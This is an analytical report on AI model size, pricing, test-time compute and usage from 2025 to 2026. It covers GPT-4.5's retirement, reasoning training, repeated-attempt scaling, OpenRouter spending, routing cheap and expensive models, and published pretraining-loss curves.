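| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
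| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Paid freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but o3-mini did better on science, mathematics and bug fixing. GPT-4.5's clearest strength was factual knowledge. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that the model correctly answered 78% of a set of questions about people, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1, a larger reasoning model. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of request.

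OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. These were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices at the time, $2.50 and $10. The engineer Glenn Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, gives ratios of 15 and 10 because he used GPT-4o's older prices of $5 and $15.

A model's price is a poor guide to its size. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimated that GPT-4.5 was about five times as large as GPT-4o. It assumed that serving costs rise faster than size, because larger models have to be spread over more chips, and that OpenAI charged an extra markup to discourage use. In Erdil's comparison of two Llama models, price instead rose more slowly than size.

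OpenAI had warned at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep the model in the API. On April 14, it released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and set July 14 as GPT-4.5's last day in the API. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4.5 because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with faster responses. The presenters at GPT-4.1's launch also joked that they needed the GPUs back, according to The Decoder. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified (54.6% to 38.0%) and AIME 2024 (48.1% to 36.7%), but lower on GPQA (66.3% to 69.5%) and on OpenAI's test of following difficult instructions (49.1% to 54.0%).

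Developers were divided over the withdrawal in a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One wrote that GPT-4.1 was still far from GPT-4.5's quality, and another was reluctant to keep using GPT-4.5 because of the cost. OpenAI published no usage figures, so outsiders do not know how many customers paid for GPT-4.5. At about the same time, OpenAI was charging $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, a reasoning model, so a high price alone did not make a model unsellable.

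### Training a model to reason

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. They give the model a hard problem and let it write a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A program checks the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful chains more likely and failed ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to reason in ways that lead to correct answers.

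Reasoning training works best when a program can check the answer, so developers have used it most for mathematics and code. The AI Futures Project guesses that o1 began as GPT-4o. If so, reasoning training raised the score on AIME 2024 from 13.1% to 74.3% without a larger model. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 33.2% to 41.0%.

### Many attempts and a checker

A model can also answer the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

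1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 250 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 2,302 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% | 230 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% | 45 |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 11 |

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Roberts and colleagues point out that using the average success rate for a whole test gives too high a result, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, which the formula turns into 89% of problems solved after ten attempts at each, but the model would solve only about 50%.

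In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported bugs. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed about 99% of them.

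The share of problems solved often followed a regular curve:

share solved ≈ e^(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative fitted constants. The group took the form from OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and replaced training computation with the number of attempts. A curve of this kind through the two SWE-bench results gives 39% at 25 attempts and 70% at 2,500, so each tenfold increase in cost raises the score by less than the one before.

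Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean. For ordinary math word problems, the group tried choosing the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. With 100 attempts per problem, Llama 3 8B produced a correct answer at least once on 82.9% of problems, and with 10,000 attempts on 98.4%. But over the same increase in attempts, the best method of choosing an answer improved accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite likewise depends on having tests that can confirm a correct fix, which a programmer facing a new bug may not have.

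Small models can be the better buy when there is a checker. With equal arithmetic, Llama 3 8B solved more problems than Llama 3 70B on three of four tests, but the larger model was almost always better on programming contests. No number of attempts helps if p is close to zero, and the older Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts. At 2024 API prices, the group compared three models on SWE-bench Lite:

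| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost | Cost per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

### Extra computation or a larger model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined when using more computation to answer a question works better than using a larger model. It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2, given extra computation, with a model about 14 times as large that gave one answer per problem. The test set was 500 competition problems for high-school students.

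The smaller model used its extra computation either to revise its own answers, which it was specially trained to do, or to search through partial solutions while a second model scored each step. Without a way to pick the best version, revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. On easy questions, a longer search sometimes made results worse because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong.

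To make the comparison fair, the group gave both models the same total computation for training and use. A model M times as large takes M times as much arithmetic in both. If the smaller model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and would write Q tokens with one answer per question, it can multiply its computation per question by a factor x:

6ND + x × 2NQ = M × (6ND + 2NQ)

x = M + 3(M − 1) × D / Q

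For M = 14 and the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered, this gives:

| Tokens written in use, relative to training tokens | Extra computation the smaller model can afford per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

A smaller model takes much less computation to train, and the computation saved can be used to answer questions. If the model is used little, each question can get a large share of that saving. With heavy use, the saving is divided among many questions, so the smaller model can use little more than 14 times as much computation on each.

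Giving the smaller model extra computation usually worked better than using the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when use was light. The larger model usually did better on hard questions, especially under heavy use. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions, which the smaller model almost never got right. The smaller model had one advantage in the comparison, because the larger one had no extra attempts or scoring model. The larger model also had no more training text than the smaller one, so a large model trained on proportionately more text might have done better.

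Snell's group also found that choosing the method by question difficulty could match a simple best-of-many approach with as little as a quarter of the computation. They judged difficulty from 2,048 trial answers per question and did not count the computation used to generate them.

Later work found much larger gains for small models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model with well-chosen test-time methods beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 math problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1. The best method depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty generated 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. They also found that no single method was best everywhere, though the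 best achievable results kept improving with more computation.

All of these comparisons start with finished models. Roberts and colleagues instead chose model size, training text and number of attempts together, by adding a term to Chinchilla's formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

G and γ are fitted constants, and the loss now refers to the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training may use up to 6ND FLOP, and answering up to 2Nk FLOP per token. With both budgets fixed, a model that is 1% larger gets 1% less text and 1% fewer attempts. At the best size, the gain from more parameters just balances both losses:

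αA / N^α = βB / D^β + γG / k^γ

Chinchilla's condition has only the first term on the right-hand side. With the extra term, the best model is smaller and trains on more text. The formula had an average error of 2.8% when predicting the results of models not used to fit it.

In the group's experiments, small overtrained models performed best on all eight tasks, but the evidence is weak for some of them. On a set of school science questions, the best overtrained model succeeded 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the best conventional model. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking the answers.

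### GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a reasoning model, in three sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the largest, one-sixtieth and one-fifteenth of GPT-4.5's. These are the output prices and scores for all three, with GPT-4.5 for comparison:

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
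|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $150 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| GPQA | 69.5% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 71.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0% | 74.9% | 71.0% | 54.7% |
| Aider polyglot (editing code) | 44.9% | 88.0% | 71.6% | 48.4% |

Even GPT-5 nano beat GPT-4.5 on all three tests, at 1/375 of the output price. Reasoning helps most on tests like these, and the GPT-5 scores come from its highest reasoning setting. The table doesn't cover factual recall or writing, where GPT-4.5 was strongest. Within the GPT-5 family, the larger model scored higher on every test in the table. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 3 points on GPQA and 16 on code editing.

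Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model with a smaller training run than its predecessor. The exact figures are uncertain and cover only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In spring 2025, AI Futures Project had expected GPT-5 to be about the same size as GPT-4.5 but to use more training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP.

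Epoch AI's explanation starts with how little computation reasoning training needed. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training computation improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining computation. By a rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, matching it would now take $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

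OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. But a larger model takes longer to work through the practice problems, and each experiment on it costs more. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI did not have time for a slower project. A smaller model's lower running costs may also have been a reason for the choice, though OpenAI could have reduced running costs by distilling a larger model into a smaller one.

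### The price of a long answer

Reasoning tokens count as output, and customers pay for them at the same rate as for the answer. A small model that writes much more can therefore cost more than a large one. These costs assume a prompt of 1,000 tokens and the API prices of 2025:

| Model | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 10,000 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-5 | 1,000 | 1.1 cents |
| GPT-5 mini | 10,000 | 2.0 cents |
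| GPT-5 | 10,000 | 10.1 cents |
| GPT-4.5 | 1,000 | 22.5 cents |

A smaller model saves money only if its price per token falls by a larger factor than its token count rises. GPT-5 mini costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5, but if it writes ten times as many tokens, its answer costs almost twice as much. GPT-5 nano costs 1/25 as much per token as GPT-5, so its answer still costs less with ten times as many tokens.

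A small model that writes a long answer can use more computation than a larger model that writes a short one. A 10-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while a 50-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 takes half that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, measures the computation used by test-time methods as the number of model runs times the tokens per run. Longer answers also take up more memory in the KV cache, which leaves room for fewer users at once.

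The table also helps explain GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5. For the price of a 1,000-token answer from GPT-4.5, a customer could buy about 22,000 tokens from GPT-5.

Test-time compute can make a model too expensive to sell. In December 2024, OpenAI announced high scores for an early version of its o3 model. On one set of puzzles, it made 1,024 attempts at each task. AI Futures Project estimates that this cost about 100 times as much as running the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and believes that OpenAI dropped the early version for that reason. GPT-5 customers can choose among four levels of reasoning effort, since longer reasoning adds little on some tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored higher than o3 with 22% fewer output tokens, so better training can also shorten answers.

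### Why OpenAI stepped back from size

Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that making models larger was no longer worthwhile. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that gains from scaling seemed to be slowing. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws." Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

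GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test in OpenAI's launch comparison, so its scores do not show that increasing model size had stopped helping. It led GPT-4o by 24 points on factual questions, a gain that long reasoning did not provide, since o3-mini scored 15%. For mathematics and programming, however, reasoning training on a smaller model gave larger gains for much less money.

Limited computing capacity also made it hard to keep increasing model size. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute to continue the growth seen across earlier GPT models. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 was already too large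 to train on any single cluster, so the company had to spread its training over several. Andrew Lohn told the publication Transformer that deciding how to use compute involved a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and running the model.

The evidence fits this explanation better than the claim that larger models had stopped improving. Settling the matter would require a GPT-4.5-sized model with full reasoning training, which OpenAI did not release in 2025. AI Futures Project saw arguments that a larger model might give reasoning training a better foundation, and that the quality of the practice problems might limit models of every size equally.

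Epoch AI expected gains from reasoning training to be cheap only temporarily. By one estimate, developers could increase the computation for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget would grow in eight months to $200 million, the assumed pretraining cost of GPT-4.5. After that, tripling post-training spending would roughly double the whole training budget, and more pretraining would again be competitive with more reasoning training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more computation to train than GPT-4.5.

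## Which models people use and what they pay (2025–2026)

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 without publishing how many customers had used it, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what buyers want. Later evidence is better, but it supports the claim that people prefer smaller models only by some measures. Small models get most of the downloads of open models, but on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, small open models have been losing their share of tokens to larger ones. Buyers there also spend heavily on strong, expensive models, especially for programming.

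### Downloads

Small models are still downloaded more than large ones, as they were when Lohn collected download counts in 2023. Among open models whose size is known, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). Models above 70 billion parameters had 3% of downloads in 2026.

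As in 2023, many of these downloads have nothing to do with chatbots or coding assistants. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is several years old, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them, and it cannot write text. No model released in 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to separate real use from automatic traffic. They obtained Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Old models still had suspiciously high counts, partly because vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads a 125-million-parameter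 model from Meta during its software tests. For many comparisons, they therefore counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

In a sample of the most popular models, text generators accounted for only about 20% of downloads in 2025. Image generators accounted for 23%, as did models that classify text or index it for search.

The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few downloads of very large models can produce this pattern. If 32 people download a model with 406 million parameters and one person downloads DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, the average is 20.7 billion and the median is still 406 million. Longpre and colleagues concluded that some users with powerful hardware had moved to much larger models while most developers had not. Storing parameters with fewer bits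 made that move easier, and the share of downloads going to models compressed this way rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *EfficientLLM* that 4-bit storage reduced memory use by a factor of up to 3.9 and lowered average task scores by 3 to 5%.

Small models get more downloads partly because developers release more of them. Among the ten most popular models in each size class, Hugging Face (2026) found that the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion. Individual large models can still get more downloads than some of the most popular small ones. *The ATOM Report* (2026) gives 37.8 million downloads for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a quarter as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but more than the tenth most popular model in Llama's size class.

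All these counts leave out closed models, which nobody can download. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of language model usage and 95% of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, buyers pay nearly five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

### Tokens

OpenRouter gives programmers access to models from more than 60 providers through one account, so it can record which models they choose when several are equally easy to use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of prompts and replies sent through OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025.

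Closed models processed most of the tokens, although open models had reached about a third by late 2025. The size comparison covers only open models, because the makers of closed ones rarely disclose their sizes. It counts models below 15 billion parameters as small, those from 15 to 70 billion as medium, and anything larger as large. Small models lost share to medium and large ones over the year, even though developers kept releasing more of them. Medium models had hardly any users until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024.

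OpenRouter's data excludes people who run small models on their own computers, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledged that total use of small models might have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes the same objection. The data also excludes ChatGPT conversations and companies that buy directly from a developer. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because its user base is limited and its traffic leans toward models that are hard to buy elsewhere.

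Cheap models have since gained ground on OpenRouter. In mid-2026, the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn reported that the platform's six most popular models all came from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu, with Claude Opus 4.7 seventh (龙, 2026, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*).

Cheap models are often large. MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) mostly release very large models, according to theCUBE Research, and in each of the first seven months of 2026 the largest open model from a Chinese developer had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Many of these models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, are mixtures of experts, so a provider with enough customers can sell them cheaply, but hardly anyone could run them on a personal computer.

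### Money

Spending is more concentrated in expensive models than tokens are. Aubakirova and colleagues list the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for several models, including discounts for reused prompts, together with the number of tokens each model processed. Multiplying the two gives the spending. In this table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tokens and spending are both set to 100:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens | Spending |
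|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 93 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | $0.39 | 48 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | $34.07 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | $0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash processed two-thirds as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but users spent a twentieth as much on it. The two cheapest models in the table, both small, had almost no users. The two most expensive also had almost none, though one of them, GPT-5 Pro, had only just come out. Aubakirova and colleagues picked these models as examples of different kinds of demand, so the table does not show market shares.

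Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of programming spending for most of that time, although customers could have switched to models that cost a tenth as much. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among those who started later.

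The group also fitted a line to usage against price for all the models. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, which they took as a sign that demand is not very sensitive to price. On this line, a model that costs a tenth as much as another would have about 15% more usage.

The line does not show how a provider's usage would change if it changed its own price. If it did, a provider could double its price and lose only about 4% of its usage, and no one would have a reason to offer discounts. The line compares different models, and the better ones tend to cost more. Their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise drive away, so the two effects partly cancel. Separating the effects of price and quality would require data on the same model at different prices, for instance before and after a price cut.

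Aubakirova and colleagues also suggest that very cheap models led people to use AI for many more tasks, which sharply increased total use. That may be true, but it fits poorly with their flat line, which implies that a tenfold price cut would barely increase use and so would reduce spending by almost 90%. They did not formally test the idea.

### The case for small models in agents

Most steps in an AI agent's work require a separate call to a language model. Peter Belcak and colleagues argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models could handle most of these calls. They defined a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

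The argument for using small models in agents is that the calls are narrow. An agent may ask a model thousands of times to extract a date from an email or fill in the arguments of a command. The program that reads the answer needs it in one fixed format, so a model's ability to write poetry or discuss history is wasted. A developer can record the calls, collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each kind, and fine-tune a small model on them in a few GPU-hours. Small models had already caught up on some skills that agents need. For example, Salesforce's 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools.

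Belcak and colleagues put the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a model with 70 to 175 billion. They also went through three open-source agents and estimated how many of their calls a specialized small model could reliably take over. If every call in an agent originally costs the same, the savings would be:

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Remaining cost, small calls at 1/10 | Remaining cost, small calls at 1/30 |
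|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | 64% | 61% |
| MetaGPT | Writes software as a simulated company | 60% | 46% | 42% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through their screens | 70% | 37% | 32% |

Cutting the small model's price by two-thirds barely changes the total cost, because most of the bill comes from calls that still need the large model. The real savings would probably be smaller, since easy calls also tend to be short.

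These percentages are the group's own judgments, which they did not test by running the agents with small models. Small losses in reliability add up over a long task. If a small model takes over 12 of an agent's 20 calls, and each of those 12 has an extra 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, about 11% of tasks that would have succeeded will now fail.

One objection to using small models is that scaling laws imply a larger model of the same generation will do better on any language task. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling laws compare models of the same design, whereas developers can choose a different design for a small model, fine-tune it for the task and let it reason for longer. That is a good answer for narrow tasks with plenty of examples, but a weaker one for planning or recovering from unexpected errors, where they too expect large models to keep an advantage.

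Belcak and colleagues were less sure about the objection that large models benefit from economies of scale. A provider of one popular general model can fill its batches all day, while a company that runs ten specialized models for its own agents may leave most of its chips idle. By the simple formula for chip time, a 7-billion-parameter model serving 8 users at once costs as much per token as a 70-billion-parameter model serving 80. Belcak and colleagues conceded that the question was unsettled, though they expected better scheduling software to help.

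Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Position*, made a broader case for research on "downscaling", or keeping performance while cutting model size, data and computation. They combined Kaplan's exponent for model size, about 0.08, with an estimate that the carbon emissions of training grow in proportion to parameters times tokens. A 10% improvement in performance would then take 1.1^12.5, or about 3.3 times, the emissions. (The paper has "329% more", but 3.29 times as much is 229% more.)

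This calculation assumes that task performance follows the same power law as loss, which is not true for many tasks. It also leaves out emissions from running the model, and including them would strengthen the argument for smaller models. Its main point, that making a model larger is an expensive way to improve it, already follows from the scaling laws. The calculation does not show whether the improvement is worth the price, because that depends on how much a mistake costs the buyer.

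### The falling price of a given score

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost 28 cents in six months, 8 cents in a year and 2 cents in 18 months.

The rate at which prices fall varies between tests. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate of 13-fold a year. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.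 At the average rate, a fall of that size takes about nine months.

Leading open models reach scores similar to those of closed models on some benchmarks two to five months later, and cost about a tenth as much in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's fall 2026 report. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on a test of designing a web page in one attempt. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5's was $50.

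The price of the strongest models has fallen much less. In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the standard version of GPT-4 and $120 for a version that accepted longer prompts. Fable 5's $50 is only a sixth below the standard price. If the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell 13-fold a year for three years, it would end up about 2,000 times lower. Customers who keep buying the best model are paying a roughly similar price per token for a far more capable model, and many of them are using more tokens. On OpenRouter, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, and the average reply from about 150 to 400.

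### When a cheaper model costs more

Amazon released Ergo, an open model, on December 1, 2026. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Per task passed, Ergo costs about an eighth as much as Opus, assuming a failed task costs nothing beyond the price of the attempt.

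Let c be the cost of an attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and F the cost of a failure, such as the time a programmer spends finding and fixing the mistake. The expected cost of a task is

c + (1 − p) × F

With Opus's price per task as the unit, this is 0.1 + 0.35F for Ergo and 1 + 0.15F for Opus. Ergo is cheaper if

0.1 + 0.35F < 1 + 0.15F

which means that F must be below 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 times what Opus charges for a task:

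| Cost of a failure, in Opus tasks | Expected cost with Ergo | Expected cost with Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 4.5 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 17.60 | 8.50 |

If Opus costs $2 per task, the break-even point is $9, or nine minutes of work for a programmer paid $60 an hour. Few bugs take less time than that to find and fix. For a first draft that someone will rewrite anyway, a failure costs almost nothing, so Ergo is the better buy. This difference may explain why OpenRouter's customers spent so much on Claude for programming while using cheap models for many other things.

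Falling prices can make the stronger model more attractive. If both models became cheaper by the same factor, so that Opus cost 30 cents per task, the break-even point would drop from $9 to $1.35. The programmer's time would still cost the same, so Opus would be the cheaper choice for more tasks. Falling prices favor the cheaper model only if its pass rate also catches up.

### Passing failures to a stronger model

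Buyers don't have to choose a single model. They can try Ergo first, check the result, and pass the task to Opus only if Ergo has failed. If the check always catches failures and costs nothing, the average price per task is

0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45

or 45% of the price of using Opus for everything. The quality is at least as good. Even if Opus solves no task that it would not have solved on its own, and fails every task that both models find too hard, the combination passes 85%. If the two models' failures were independent, it would pass about 95%, but models tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

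With a perfect check, Ergo alone is cheapest if a failure costs less than 1.75 times as much as an Opus task. Above that, combining the two is cheapest, so using Opus alone never makes sense.

Programmers can often run tests, but tests miss some mistakes. Let d be the share of Ergo's failures that the check catches, and suppose again that the combination can never do better than Opus. The average price is then 0.1 + 0.35d, and the share of tasks that end in failure is 0.35 − 0.2d. Trying Ergo first beats using Opus for everything as long as F stays below

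(0.9 − 0.35d) / (0.2 × (1 − d))

| Failures caught | Average price | Tasks passed | Combination beats Opus alone if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 65% | 4.5 Opus tasks |
| 50% | 0.28 | 75% | 7.3 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 81% | 15.5 |
| 95% | 0.43 | 84% | 57 |
| All | 0.45 | 85% | any amount |

The quality of the check matters more than the exact price of the cheap model. If the check catches 95% of failures, a buyer can still start with Ergo even if mistakes are quite expensive. If the check also wrongly sent 10% of Ergo's correct answers to Opus, the average price would rise by 0.065. The check takes time and money, and a user whose task goes to both models waits for two attempts.

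A program can instead predict how hard a task is and send it straight to the right model. With perfect predictions, Ergo would get the 65% of tasks it can solve and Opus the rest, for an average price of 0.415. That saves only 0.035 compared with trying Ergo first, because Ergo's failed attempts cost so little. Predicting difficulty is more useful when the cheap model is slow or the price gap is narrower.

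Companies have started to control their bills by routing, or sending different tasks to different models. According to a UBS report of June 2026, about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, and routing was a central method. Companies reserve the most expensive models for complex reasoning, important code and long documents, and give simple tasks to cheaper ones. The price difference can be tenfold even within one company's range. Anthropic's output prices ran from $5 per million tokens for Haiku 4.5 to $50 for its top model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default in agents and calling a large model only for the hardest cases, as Belcak and colleagues had also proposed.

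With routing, small models can complete most tasks while large models account for most of the revenue. In the example with a perfect check, Ergo attempts every task and completes 65% of them. The other 35% go to Opus, which accounts for 78% of the spending.

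## OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining loss (2026)

The companies that sell the strongest models rarely publish how well those models predict text, so outsiders have judged the effect of bigger training runs from task scores and prices. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Anthropic replied with its own curve on December 4. Loss is still falling at both companies, and at OpenAI it has fallen much faster since early 2026. But neither company gave the size of its models or the computation used to train them. The curves are therefore evidence that pretraining still improves models, but weaker evidence that a large model is worth its running cost.

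### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured its models after pretraining and before post-training, on a fixed set of its own program code that it had kept out of the training text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the most recent models. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, as a geometric average:

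| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better text prediction. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but said he did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

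*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that earlier falls in loss came with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. People matched those advances to the falls in loss only afterward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In 2020, GPT-3's developers could likewise forecast its loss but not its arithmetic ability.

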